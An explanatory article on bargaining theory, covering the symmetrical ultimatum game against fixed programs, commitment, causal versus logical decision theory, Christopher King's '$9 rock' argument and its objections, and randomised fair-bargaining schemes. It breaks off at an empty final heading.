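# The symmetrical ultimatum game against a fixed program, and what changes when agents can read each other's code

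## The ultimatum game, its symmetrical version and fixed opponents

The ultimatum game is a two-player bargaining game that economists use to study how people divide a gain that exists only if they agree on the division. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money, usually $10 in textbook examples. If the other player, the responder, accepts, each gets the proposed amount. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. They play once, without haggling. EconPort's *Ultimatum Game*, a page in an online handbook of experimental economics, credits Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze with introducing the game to the literature in 1982. It compares the game to the last stage of real negotiations, such as when a firm offers a union its final contract and a strike may cost them both if the union rejects it.

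The symmetrical ultimatum game removes the two roles. Both players name a positive whole number of dollars at the same time. If the numbers add up to $10 or less, each player gets the amount they named; otherwise, both get nothing. This version comes from *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational*, a post on the forum LessWrong about opponents that never adjust their demands. Suppose a program always demands $9. A player who faces it does best by demanding $1, because any higher demand leaves both with nothing. But a player known to accept $1 gives others a reason to send programs that demand $9. The strength of that reason depends on what each side can learn about the other before making its demand.

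### How the two games correspond

A responder in the ordinary game can decide beforehand on the smallest offer he will accept. A proposer who offers some amount in effect demands the rest of the $10 for herself. They agree when her offer is at least his minimum, which means that her demand and his minimum add up to no more than $10. A demand in the symmetrical game therefore represents both the amount a proposer keeps and the least a responder will accept. The other person gets either $1 or nothing when facing a proposer who always offers $1, a responder who accepts nothing below $9, or a player who always demands $9.

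The symmetrical game differs slightly from the ordinary one. If a proposer in the ordinary game offers $5 to a responder who would have settled for $2, the responder gets $5. In the symmetrical game, players who demand $5 and $2 get those amounts, and nobody gets the remaining $3. The timing also differs, because a responder in the ordinary game knows the offer when he answers it, and game theorists have built a good deal on that.

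### Nash's demand game and its equilibria

Apart from its restriction to whole dollars, the symmetrical game is what economists now call the Nash demand game, in which two bargainers state their demands at once and get them if the demands are compatible. John Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, a 1950 paper for the RAND Corporation, proposed two ways to analyze bargaining. One is to lay down axioms that a reasonable solution should satisfy, and the other is to model the negotiation as a non-cooperative game, in which each player chooses separately. The journal version, published in 1953 under the same title, extended his earlier treatment of bargaining to situations where threats play a role. The lecture slides *Behavioural Economics* trace the demand game to that version.

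Authors differ on what happens to money that nobody claims. In *Splitting a Pie*, Connell and Rasmusen give the example of two players who bid for 20% and 30% of a pie. Under the "take what you bid" rule, which most people now associate with Nash's name, the players get 20% and 30%, and nobody gets the other half. According to Connell and Rasmusen, Nash himself divided the leftover equally, which would give the players 45% and 55%. The symmetrical ultimatum game follows the "take what you bid" rule.

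To solve such a game, one looks for best responses, the choices that pay a player most given what the other player does. Against a demand of $7, the best response is to demand $3, because a higher demand would prevent a deal and a lower one would earn less. In general, the best response to a demand of d dollars, for any d from 1 to 9, is 10 − d. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing theirs alone.

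Every split that adds up to exactly $10 is therefore an equilibrium, from $9 and $1 through $5 and $5 to $1 and $9. That makes nine of them, where Nash's version with divisible money has a continuum. There are also equilibria in which both players demand $10 or more. Each then gets nothing, and since the lowest permitted demand is $1, neither can repair matters alone. These are fragile, because a demand of $10 can never earn anything whatever the other player does, while a demand of $1 sometimes can. (A demand of $10 against one of $9 is no equilibrium at all, since the player asking for ten could come down to one and collect it.)

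Players may also randomise. A player will mix between two demands only if both earn the same on average, since otherwise it would be better to always make the more profitable one. Suppose each player demands either $9 or $1. A demand of $1 always brings in $1, because it is compatible with both of the other player's possible demands. A demand of $9 brings in $9 if the other player demands $1, and otherwise nothing. If the other player demands $1 with probability p, a demand of $9 is worth 9p dollars on average. The two demands are worth the same when 9p = 1, so each player demands $1 with probability 1/9 and $9 with probability 8/9. No third demand does better. For example, a demand of $8 also succeeds only when the other player demands $1, so it is worth 8/9 of a dollar on average.

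In 81 plays, on average, both players demand $9 in 64 plays and get nothing. Sixteen plays end in a nine-to-one split, eight in each direction. In the remaining play, both demand $1 and $8 goes unclaimed. Each player therefore earns 8 × 9 + 8 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 81 dollars, or $1 a play, the same as by always demanding $1 against a fixed program that demands $9.

The same calculation works for any low demand a below $5 paired with the high demand 10 − a. Each player chooses the low demand with probability a/(10 − a) and earns a dollars on average.

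| Each player demands | Probability of the higher demand | Expected payoff to each | Plays in which both get nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 or $9 | 8/9 | $1 | 79% |
| $2 or $8 | 3/4 | $2 | 56% |
| $3 or $7 | 4/7 | $3 | 33% |
| $4 or $6 | 1/3 | $4 | 11% |

The players need not mix in the same way. Suppose one player demands $1 with probability 2/3 and $4 otherwise, while the other demands $6 with probability 1/4 and $9 otherwise. This is also an equilibrium, with expected payoffs of $1 and $6, and both players get nothing in a quarter of plays. All these equilibria have a property that Connell and Rasmusen call balance, which means that for each demand one player might make, the other might make a demand that adds up to exactly $10 with it. Without balance, one of the players could raise a low demand at no extra risk. Connell and Rasmusen also work out equilibria in which the players spread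 their demands over a whole range. If the demands are whole dollars from $1 to $9, each player demands $9 half the time, has an expected payoff of $1, and gets nothing in about 77% of plays.

Some of this waste comes from the rule about leftovers. Connell and Rasmusen prefer a rule under which compatible bidders share the whole pie in proportion to their bids. For bids of 10% and 90%, their formulas then give an expected payoff of 18% of the pie instead of 10%, but the players still fail to agree in 64% of cases, down from 79%.

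With this many equilibria, a player cannot work out what to demand from the payoffs alone. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, explains that economists rely on equilibrium because, if everybody believed a prediction that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would want to depart from it. That argument gives no reason to expect one equilibrium over another. Thomas Schelling's answer, which Myerson defends, is that anything in the setting or history of a game that draws the players' attention to one equilibrium may lead them to expect it, and so to play it. Economists call such an equilibrium a focal point, and an even split is an obvious candidate here. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, instead changes the game so that 50-50 is the unique equilibrium. In that model, each player chooses a level of toughness, and more toughness always brings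 more risk of breakdown.

A fixed program, or constant program, makes the same demand whatever the other player is or does. If that demand is certain to be $9, the other player no longer has to guess anyone's expectations, and the best response is to demand $1.

### Subgame perfection and the $1 offer

In the ordinary ultimatum game, theorists can discard most of these equilibria because they are not subgame perfect. A subgame is the part of a game that remains from some point onwards. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the players' strategies are best responses to each other in every subgame, including those that are never reached. In a short game, one can find such an equilibrium by working backwards from the end. A responder offered $1 can have $1 or nothing, so he accepts, and he accepts any larger offer for the same reason. The proposer can work this out, so she offers $1 and keeps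 $9. EconPort adds that if the rules allow an offer of zero, the responder is indifferent between accepting and refusing it. If he accepts, she keeps the whole $10.

If the proposer believes that the responder will accept only $9, her best response is to offer him $9. He then never has to refuse an offer, so the policy costs him nothing. The two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, but it is not subgame perfect, because refusing an offer of $1 would lose him a dollar. Myerson argues that if a threat is valuable to a player only for its influence on someone else's choice, there is no general reason to expect the player to carry it out once that choice has been made.

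Subgame perfection rules out none of the equilibria in the symmetrical game, because both players move at once and neither has to carry out a threat later. A demand of $9 does not look like a threat there, since it forms an equilibrium with a demand of $1. Myerson complains that the habit of reducing games to a single simultaneous choice tended to hide questions of credibility, and the symmetrical game is a small example of this.

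The prediction of a $1 offer also assumes that the responder considers the offer afresh when it arrives and takes whatever is best at that moment. Many human responders violate this assumption by refusing low offers. A fixed program also violates it, because it follows its code without reconsidering. If the code refuses everything below $9, a proposer who reasons backwards from what the program would gain by accepting will offer $1 and get nothing.

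### Schelling on binding oneself

A player can therefore benefit from being unable to reconsider. Schelling (1956) gave the classic statement of this idea in *An Essay on Bargaining*: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled that the idea came to him in graduate school, while he was reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* but not the book itself.

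In his example, a buyer wants to pay $16,000 for a house that the seller knows is worth $20,000 to him. The seller is unlikely to believe him if he merely says he will go no higher. But if he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, a price of $17,000 would cost him $22,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him. By making his own position worse, he has given himself a reason to refuse, and the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale. A commitment in this sense is a binding choice of future behaviour, made before the other player acts. Sending a program that demands $9 is also a commitment if nobody can alter the program once it is sent.

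Schelling distinguishes making a commitment from having it believed. The bet helps the buyer only if the seller knows about it and understands it; otherwise, Schelling writes, the buyer has given up flexibility for nothing. In the symmetrical game, a player who commits to asking for $9 and is believed gets $9 if her opponent responds in his own best interest. If he doesn't know about the commitment and asks for $5, both get nothing, and she would have done better uncommitted. A bluff can also work for as long as it is believed. A threat or demand is credible when the other player has reason to believe that the player making it will carry it out, and such reasons are often hard to give. Schelling's man on the porch, who says he will stab himself unless somebody gives him $10, is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. The announcement of Schelling's 2005 Nobel Prize in economics,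 reprinted by Indiana University, credits him with showing that a party can gain by "overtly worsening its own options", where "overtly" matters because the other party has to know that the options are worse.

Even a visible commitment may not hold. Schelling points out that the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet, and threaten to sell at $16,000 if the third party refuses. Both sides may also have the same means of committing themselves. Schelling imagines a culture where a certain oath makes any offer final. If people there bargain face to face, whoever swears first wins. If they bargain by letter, and an oath binds from the moment of signature, each may sign before the other's letter arrives, and then no sale is possible.

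### Two theories of what to do with a dollar

Decision theorists disagree about whether a rational responder needs such a device. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best causal consequences, taking the other player's behaviour as given. A CDT responder who has been offered $1 can no longer affect the offer, and accepting makes him a dollar richer than refusing would, so he accepts. Subgame perfection also requires him to accept, and a proposer who knows that he follows CDT has no reason to offer more.

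Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of theories in which an agent chooses as if setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. Suppose the proposer can work out in advance how the responder will answer each offer. For LDT, his answer to $1 then affects whether she offers $1 at all. She offers $1 if his procedure accepts it, but does better to offer $5 if his procedure refuses $1 and accepts $5. An LDT responder therefore refuses $1 from a proposer who predicted his answer and based her offer on it. If her offer did not depend on any prediction of him, refusing gains nothing and he takes the dollar. The minimum offer he should accept is less clear, and *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* concedes that the theory is "still a bit underspecified".

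The same post claims that in the symmetrical game an LDT agent always demands $9 from a CDT agent, who is left with $1. The reasoning is presumably that a CDT agent who expects a demand of $9 will ask for $1, and that the LDT agent predicts this and demands $9. This requires each agent to predict the other correctly. A CDT agent who expected a demand of $5 would ask for $5, which is incompatible with the LDT agent's demand of $9.

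A CDT responder can make threats if he can commit before an offer is made. He would sign a contract that penalises him for accepting less than $9, provided the proposer will see it, because signing causes the proposer to offer more. Without such a contract, he will accept an offer of $1. An LDT responder does not need the contract, but he depends on the proposer's ability to predict him, much as Schelling's buyer depends on the seller knowing about the bet.

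### Reading another program's code

People can rarely predict each other that well. Programs can come closer, because one program can receive another's code as input before it returns its own demand. It may compare that code with code it already holds, such as its own. It may run the other program and see what number it returns, though two programs that each begin by running the other will never finish unless something stops them. Or it may look for a proof about what the other will do. A commenter under *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* gives the example of FairBot, a program for the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does but both are better off if both cooperate. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program cooperates, and defects otherwise, so it defects against any program too intricate for such a proof. Game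 theorists call a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither side gains by switching to a different program. A constant program is very easy to read, since it may be a single line that returns 9. But the line is the same whether it came about by accident or somebody wrote it to collect nine dollars, so a player who would answer those two cases differently has to know the program's history as well as its code.

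## A rock that always demands nine dollars

The simplest fixed opponent is a $9 rock, a program that always demands $9 and that nobody made in order to gain from the demand. In *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational*, a LessWrong post from 6 November 2024, Christopher King compares such a program to a rock with "$9" painted on it. King uses the rock to argue that no agent does best in every problem, whatever decision theory it follows.

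### Why taking the dollar looks right

King opens his post by quoting an article on the ultimatum game from Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. The article advises against turning down a field's "offer" because the amount of grain is "unfair". Suppose a farmer hoped for ten sacks of grain from a field and finds enough for one. He should still harvest it, because soil and weather determined the yield, regardless of how little he would accept. Leaving the grain to rot would lose him a sack and make next year's harvest no larger.

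A tenant whose landlord offers him one sack in ten may be in a different position, because the landlord may have chosen that share expecting the tenant to accept it.

Nobody set the yield by predicting the farmer's decision, so under both CDT and LDT he should take the sack. For the same reason, under both theories a player should demand $1 from the $9 rock. The argument fails if somebody painted the number on the rock because they expected the player to give in.

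### Four players against each other

The players are the $9 rock, a $1 rock that always demands $1, and two agents that recognise their opponent before they make a demand. One agent, the yielder, gives the best response to either rock, so it demands $1 from the $9 rock and $9 from the $1 rock. The other, the refuser, also demands $9 from the $1 rock, but it never demands less than $5, so it demands $5 from the $9 rock and gets nothing. Both agents demand $5 from each other and from their own copies. The table shows how many dollars the player on the left earns against the player at the top.

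| | Against the $9 rock | Against the $1 rock | Against the yielder | Against the refuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9 rock | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| $1 rock | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Yielder | 1 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Refuser | 0 | 9 | 5 | 5 |

Each column shows what the players earn against one opponent. No player earns the most in all four columns. The yielder comes closest, since no player earns more than it does against either rock or the refuser. Against a yielder, though, the $9 rock earns $9 and another yielder earns $5.

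The refuser never earns more than the yielder here, and it earns a dollar less against the $9 rock. Refusing can earn a player more only if it changes which opponents the player meets, for example by leading people to stop sending $9 rocks to players who refuse them.

### The proof

King's argument covers every possible agent, including those that randomise. Take any agent X and consider what it does against the $9 rock.

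Suppose X always demands $1 from the $9 rock. When X plays against a copy of itself, the game pays out at most $10 and treats the two copies alike, so each earns at most $5 on average. If the rock replaced one of the copies, it would earn $9. The rock therefore does better against X than X does.

Suppose instead that X demands more than $1 from the rock with some probability q above zero. Any such demand leaves X with nothing, so X earns an average of 1 − q dollars. If q is one half, X averages 50 cents. A rock that always demands $1 earns $1 every time, so it does better than X against the $9 rock.

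Any agent X either always demands $1 from the $9 rock or sometimes demands more. Either way, there is a problem in which some other player would earn more than X. A different player does better in each of the two problems, and neither rock is a good player in general.

### What the proof assumes

The limit of $5 depends on symmetry. If the game labels its players "first" and "second", X could demand $9 from its copy whenever it is first and $1 whenever it is second, so the first copy would earn $9 every time. This barely affects the proof, because the two copies cannot earn more than $10 between them, so X earns $5 or less in at least one position. The $9 rock earns $9 in that position if X always yields to it. If X sometimes refuses the rock in either position, the calculation with 1 − q applies there. Tossing a coin for the larger share doesn't help the copies either, since each then averages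 $5.

In the comments under the post, King says he assumes that the LDT agent knows the game and its opponent. His claim that an LDT agent yields to the rock depends on this assumption. A player who thinks the opponent may be either the $9 rock or someone who demands $5 can demand $1 and be sure of getting it, or demand $5 and get nothing if the opponent is the rock. Demanding $5 pays better on average unless the chance of meeting the rock is above 80%.

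The general proof holds even if X cannot tell its opponents apart. In that case, if X always demands $1 from the $9 rock, it must also demand $1 from its copy. It then earns $1 against the copy, while the rock would earn $9. If X sometimes demands more than $1, it averages less than $1 against the rock. King argues more broadly in the comments that the result holds under any rules about who can predict whom, because two copies can never average more than $5 each.

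King's use of the word "rational" is more open to dispute. He calls one agent more rational than another in a given problem if it earns more. This follows a definition common on LessWrong, where *rationality is systematized winning* holds that whatever systematically loses is not rationality. The post makes an exception for a "pure irrationalist-rewarder", which pays people for being irrational, but says none seems to exist at present. One reader objected that winning is an outcome, not an action, so a rational agent can only try to win. The word "systematically" also matters, because King's proof finds one opponent against which an agent falls short, and that agent could still do well against almost everyone else.

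*On Functional Decision Theory*, a decision theorist's blog post criticising a version of LDT, says the standard view in the field is that a person would be better off irrational in some situations, such as blackmail. On this view, King's proof shows only who earns more dollars against whom, so someone can accept every figure in it and still say that demanding $1 from the rock was the rational choice.

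King concludes that if rationality means winning, no agent is rational in every problem, including humans. He suggests that the concept needs reformulating. One option he offers is to define rationality as LDT, which he still thinks is probably the best decision theory so far.

### Comparing players in the same place

A commenter complained that King seemed to require a rational player to do at least as well as its opponent. He wrote that the right standard is to do at least as well as any other agent would in the same position, and that a $9 rock gets nothing against another $9 rock.

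The proof already meets that standard. It compares what X and the $9 rock would each earn against X, and what X and the $1 rock would each earn against the $9 rock. It doesn't rely on the yielder leaving a game with $1 while the rock leaves with $9. Both comparisons are consistent with the $9 rock failing against copies of itself, so the objection affects neither the proof nor its conclusion.

A defender of LDT in the same thread proposed testing every agent against its own copy instead. The $9 rock then gets nothing, and LDT agents probably get $5 each. This is a reasonable problem, but it gives each agent a different opponent, whereas King compares different agents against the same opponent. An agent could get the best possible result against its own copy and still earn less against that copy than the $9 rock would.

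### Whether a rock can win anything

Another commenter argued that King's example fails whether or not somebody set up the rock. A rock has no preferences and gains nothing from nine dollars, so the commenter said it can't be more or less rational than anyone. If somebody painted the number on it and put it in front of the LDT agent, then in the commenter's view that person is the real opponent, and the game began when they set out to manipulate the agent.

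The remark about preferences is correct, but it affects only how we interpret the proof. The arithmetic would be the same if the rock were a man who always demands nine tenths of everything, out of habit and without considering what others will accept. He wants the money, and he gets $9 from any agent that yields to him as it would to the rock. If somebody planted the rock to profit from it, it was not a $9 rock in the sense the proof requires, and an agent may have good reason to treat it differently.

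The same commenter compared King's reasoning to saying that it is more rational to buy a particular lottery ticket because that ticket wins. This is a better objection to the word "rational". The rock demands $9 without working out whether its opponent will yield. It would make the same demand of another $9 rock and get nothing, so its success against a yielder depends on luck in its opponent. King replied that the LDT agent, unlike someone buying a lottery ticket, knows whom it is playing. But the rock lacks this knowledge, so its demand is no better reasoned.

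### The fair problem class

The most substantial objection in the thread is that King's problem pays players for their algorithm rather than their choices. The objection relies on a definition in LessWrong's *Fair problem class*, last edited in 2017 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of LDT's originators. In a fair problem, payoffs depend only on an agent's choices and policies, where a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. A problem that pays $10 for choosing X and nothing for choosing Y is fair. It would be unfair if it paid the $10 only to agents whose reason for choosing X is that it comes before Y in the alphabet, because an agent that chose X for the money would get nothing.

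A fair problem may still involve prediction. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts a large prize in a closed box only if it expects the player to take that box and turn down a smaller sum that is also available. The payoff depends on the player's choice and on a prediction of that choice, but not on the player's reasons for choosing. The commenter who raised the objection considered Newcomb's problem reasonable. He contrasted it with a game that pays $0 to anyone who implements LDT or has ever done so, and $100 to everyone else. Nobody would expect LDT to do well in that game, and he thought King's game was similar.

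Whether it is similar depends on why X yields. Suppose X demands $1 from anyone it predicts will demand $9. Any player who would demand $9 then earns $9 against X, whatever that player's reasons, so the problem is fair. But X earns at most $5 against its copy. A CDT agent that predicts its opponent accurately behaves this way, so the proof still applies to CDT despite the objection.

King describes an LDT agent as more selective. It will refuse to yield to a player who decides to become a $9 rock after reading his argument, or to a robot that the player builds to demand $9. In his words, "Only a truly natural $9 rock can win." Two programs with the same line of code can therefore earn different amounts from the same LDT agent because they came about in different ways. The objection is right that the definition excludes such a problem.

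A game against the $9 rock is plainly fair, since the rock demands the same amount whatever agent it faces. An agent that sometimes demands more than $1 earns less in this game than it could. An agent must therefore always yield to the $9 rock if it is to do as well as possible in every fair problem.

King answered that if a game against an LDT agent is not a fair problem, then LDT should not count as a fair agent either, and so should not be called the best theory for fair problems. He then restated the proof for any class of allowable problems, counting an agent as allowable only if playing against it is also an allowable problem. If the $9 rock is allowable, the original argument shows that no allowable agent does best on every problem in the class. The objection therefore limits the theorem without refuting it. An agent might still do best on every fair problem, but only if playing against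 that agent is not a fair problem.

The defender of LDT replied that this exclusion does not put a designer at a disadvantage. If people built an AI system as a $9 rock because rocks do well in this game, LDT agents would respond to that motive, and the system would average slightly less than $5 instead of $9. No program the designer could have chosen would have done better than LDT. King agrees that nobody can become a natural $9 rock on purpose. The two disagree about whether an agent's earnings should be compared with those of a player it could never have been. The comparison has little use for someone choosing which program to write, but it does count against the claim that an LDT agent never has reason to envy another player's result.

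### Only a no-free-lunch result?

One reader thought the theorem was true but familiar. He pointed out that for any computable decision procedure, someone can construct an environment that predicts its output and responds in the most damaging way, so that the procedure does worse than choosing at random. Such results are called no-free-lunch theorems, and King accepted the name for his own theorem but distinguished it from the well-known no-free-lunch theorem in search and optimisation, which concerns how search methods perform on average over all possible problems.

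In King's version, the opponent is either a rock that responds to nothing or another copy of the agent, so the problem does not need an environment designed to do harm. King was also arguing against the belief that LDT never regrets being LDT because it can imitate whichever agent does better. Imitation fails against another LDT agent, which knows that the player did not have to demand $9 and can refuse to yield even if the player has rewritten its own code to make the demand. King concludes that the player will regret not having been a fixed program from the start.

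Under the no-free-lunch reading, the proof still holds, but less follows from it. Some agents can still be better than others even if every agent falls short somewhere. Suppose a player is equally likely to meet each of the four opponents in the table. The yielder then averages $5, the refuser $4.75, the $9 rock $4.50 and the $1 rock $1. If three opponents in four are yielders and the rest are refusers, the $9 rock averages $6.75, while the yielder and the refuser each average $5. Which player does best overall depends on how often each kind of opponent turns up.

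Another commenter suggested that an LDT agent could avoid King's first problem by yielding to the rock only some of the time. King answered that such an agent falls short in the other problem, against the rock itself. If the agent refuses with probability q, the rock averages 9(1 − q) dollars. To keep that average at $5 or less, the agent must refuse at least four times in nine. It then averages at most 56 cents, while a rock that always demands $1 would get a dollar. If the agent refuses less often, it falls short in both problems.

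## A responder whose rule for refusing can be read in advance

A $9 rock makes the same demand whatever its opponent does, so refusing it costs a dollar and gains nothing. In the ordinary ultimatum game, a responder can gain by refusing if the proposer reads his rule before she makes an offer. His rule is then the fixed program, and she looks for the best response to it.

### Minimum offers of one, five and nine dollars

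Suppose she cares only about her own dollars and knows that he will follow his rule. If he accepts any offer, she offers $1 and keeps $9. If he refuses everything below $5, she offers $5, because a lower offer earns her nothing and a higher one gives money away. If he refuses everything below $9, she offers $9. His earnings therefore depend on which offers he would have refused.

The same effect can appear in models of evolution. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, rework a model by Nowak and colleagues in which a responder always loses something by refusing an offer. But if proposers can find out the lowest offer a responder will accept, a responder who accepts less than others do may also be offered less.

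The Arbital article on the ultimatum game, which Yudkowsky last edited in August 2016, explains how a program that follows LDT might arrive at a minimum of $9. As responder, the program first searches for a proof that some policy would earn it $10. When it finds none, it searches for a proof that some policy would earn it $9. Refusing every offer below $9 is such a policy if the proposer follows CDT and simulates the program's answer to every possible offer. As proposer against a CDT responder, the program runs a similar search, finds that the responder would accept $1, and offers $1.

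This strategy stops working when both players reason this way. A proposer who offers $9 to anyone who would reject a lower offer gives every responder a reason to reject lower offers, so she does better with her own rule of never offering $9. *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* describes the result as a race to commit first.

The $9 minimum earns less as more proposers refuse to meet it. Suppose a fraction r of proposers never offer more than $5, while the rest give their best response. A responder who demands at least $9 averages 9(1 − r) dollars, and one who demands at least $5 gets $5 from every proposer. The $9 minimum is therefore worse once r exceeds 4/9.

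### Refusing some of the time

With a strict minimum of $5, a small honest disagreement about what is fair can leave both players with nothing. The Arbital article points out that this happens if the responder thinks $5 is fair and the proposer thinks $4.99 is. But if the responder accepts every offer close to $5, a proposer who knows this will deliberately offer a little less than $5. Yudkowsky's solution is for the responder to refuse low offers at random, just often enough that the proposer gains nothing by making them.

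Let p be the probability that he accepts an offer of x dollars, where x is less than 5. She keeps 10 − x dollars if he accepts and gets nothing if he refuses, so the offer is worth p(10 − x) dollars to her on average. She can always get $5 by offering $5, so a lower offer is worse for her if p(10 − x) < 5, or equivalently p < 5/(10 − x). He wants to accept as often as he can within that limit, so he sets p slightly below it.

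| Offer | Probability that he accepts | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 1 | $5 | $5 |
| $4 | just under 0.83 | just under $5 | about $3.33 |
| $3 | just under 0.71 | just under $5 | about $2.14 |
| $2 | just under 0.63 | just under $5 | about $1.25 |
| $1 | just under 0.56 | just under $5 | about $0.56 |

The shortfall should grow as the offer gets worse. In the Arbital article's figures, the responder accepts $4 with probability 83%, so the proposer gets $4.98 on average, and accepts $3 with probability 70%, so she gets $4.90.

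Other rules also make $5 her best offer. One reader suggested accepting with a probability equal to the share offered, so he accepts $4 in 40% of cases. She then averages $2.40 from offering $4 and $2.50 from offering $5. But he turns down even a fair offer half the time, and he averages $1.60 when she offers $4. The 5/(10 − x) rule accepts as often as any rule can without making a low offer more profitable for her than an offer of $5.

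All this assumes that she can read the rule of the particular responder she faces. If she knows only what responders are like in general, a few lenient ones can make it profitable to offer everyone less than $5. In another of the Arbital article's examples, most responders accept $3 with probability 70%, but some accept it with probability 90%, so offering $3 to one of them earns her $6.30 on average. If more than one responder in 14 is in the second group, she averages more than $5 by offering $3 to everyone. The others would have to refuse $3 more often to prevent this.

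### When the responder asks for too much

A proposer can use the same calculation against a responder whose minimum is too high. Samin (2024), in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, describes a responder who accepts nothing below $6. The proposer offers him $6 with a probability slightly under 5/6, and otherwise offers less, which he refuses. She averages about $3.33 and he averages slightly less than $5, so he would have done better to settle for $5. If he accepts nothing below $9, she offers $9 about 55% of the time and averages 55 cents.

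In the symmetrical game, the proposer's rule and the responder's rule are the same. Against a player who demands d dollars, where d is more than 5, demand 10 − d with a probability slightly under 5/d, and otherwise demand $5. (Samin would do this even against a rock, which not everyone accepts.)

### From a repeated prisoner's dilemma to a lottery

The idea began, without any randomising, in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). Yudkowsky imagines two agents that know each other's source code and play four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each earns 3 points in a round when both cooperate and 2 when both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other nothing. Both cooperating in all four rounds gives (12, 12), and both defecting gives (8, 8). The second agent proposes that the first cooperate throughout while the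 second defects once, which gives (9, 14). If the first refuses, the second will defect in every round.

Accepting would earn you 9 points instead of 8, but Yudkowsky thinks you should obviously refuse, because otherwise agents that can read your code will never offer you anything better. If (12, 12) is fair, you should accept less than 12 only when the other agent also gets less than 12.

This still allows some compromises. Suppose the other agent sincerely thinks that (11, 13) is fair. If you agreed to that, you would reward agents for having convenient opinions about fairness. But you can safely agree to (10, 11), which beats (8, 8) for both of you and leaves the other agent worse off than if it had accepted (12, 12). Yudkowsky suggests that each side prepare a list of deals, each worse for both sides than the one before, such as (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98). Unless either side's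 idea of fairness is very skewed, the two lists should meet.

An ultimatum game has no outcome between a deal and no deal, so the responder has no such list to work down. A lottery can give intermediate results on average. A commenter under the 2013 post proposed one in which the responder accepts (11, 13) with probability 80% and otherwise falls back to (8, 8). The other agent then averages 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12 points, the same as from the fair deal. Samin notes that this leaves the other agent indifferent, and that the responder should accept slightly less often so that the unfair demand earns less than the fair deal.

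The Arbital article applied the lottery to the ultimatum game, and Yudkowsky later taught it through his novel *planecrash*, where children divide 12 jellychips and accept a 7:5 split with a probability slightly under 6/7. Samin extends it to threats in general. In his version of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each loses 100 points if neither swerves. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 point and the other gains 5. Samin takes 2 points each as fair, which is what they would average by tossing a coin to decide who swerves. If one driver has committed herself to going straight, a driver following Samin's rule swerves with probability 97%, so that she averages 1.85 points instead of 2. He loses almost 4 points on average, whereas he would lose 1 by always swerving, so the rule leaves him worse off if it fails to deter her.

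### Giving each side what the other thinks fair

Stuart Armstrong replied to the 2013 post with a scheme that wastes less. Each player names a fair division, and each then gets the amount that the other player named for them. Suppose the responder thinks each should get $5, while the proposer thinks she should get $6 and he should get $4. She gets $5, he gets $4, and $1 is wasted. With the lottery, she would average slightly less than $5 and he about $3.33, so Armstrong's scheme is better for both. The symmetrical game allows a payout of $5 and $4, which is impossible in the ordinary ultimatum game.

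In this scheme, what a player says affects only the other player's payment, so nobody gains by exaggerating. A player can also hurt the other side without losing anything. The proposer could declare that $1 is fair for the responder and still collect her $5. A commenter called players "pirates" if they pick the outcome that is worst for the other side when several are equally good for them. In Yudkowsky's version, every step down costs the proposer something, and the commenter thought that even a tiny cost would deter pirates.

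The thread also contains an argument that the two proposals converge if sufficiently intelligent agents can read each other's decision procedures perfectly. Such agents have reason to make the penalties as small as possible, so the result approaches Armstrong's. Yudkowsky was concerned with a mixed population, in which a few agents will accept an exploitative split, like the soft responders who accept $3 too often. The penalties must then outweigh what others could gain by meeting those agents.

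### Garrabrant's fair sets

Cooperative game theorists usually look for a division that is fair for the whole group. In *Cooperative Oracles*, Garrabrant (2017) instead lets each player specify its own view of fairness and turns Yudkowsky's 2013 proposal into a general procedure for any number of players.

An outcome r specifies every player's strategy, including any randomising. Player i has a "fair set" Fᵢ of outcomes in which it does not regard itself as exploited, though it may be exploiting others. Garrabrant requires that, whatever the other players do, player i has some response that it regards as unexploited, and that these responses do not change too abruptly as the others change theirs. Formally, a function fᵢ with a closed graph assigns to each outcome r a non-empty convex set of player i's strategies, and r belongs to Fᵢ exactly when player i's own strategy in r belongs to fᵢ(r).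 Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that at least one outcome lies in every player's fair set. The procedure picks one of these shared outcomes that is Pareto optimal among them, meaning that no other shared outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off.

He tests this on a prisoner's dilemma in which the players cooperate with probabilities p and q and earn 2q − p and 2p − q, respectively. If each player objects only when the other earns more, the outcomes both accept are those with p = q. In the best of these, both players always cooperate and earn 1 each.

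In a harder example, each player thinks it should cooperate 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. Each is willing to earn less than 1.1, but for every unit it gives up, the other's payoff must fall from 0.8 by at least 0.1. If the first player cooperates with probability p and the second with probability q, the first player's condition limits p to at most (40q + 23)/70, and the second player's limit is the same with p and q exchanged. The best outcome that satisfies both has p = q = 23/30. Each player then earns about 0.77, which is less than the 1 they would each get if both always cooperated but much more than the zero they would get if both always defected.

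Garrabrant's procedure sometimes has to choose arbitrarily among several outcomes. If one player always cooperates and considers that fair, and the other objects only to earning less than its opponent, then every value of p is acceptable to both. The resulting outcomes range from (1, 1) to (2, −1), and all of them are Pareto optimal.

### The cost of honest disagreement

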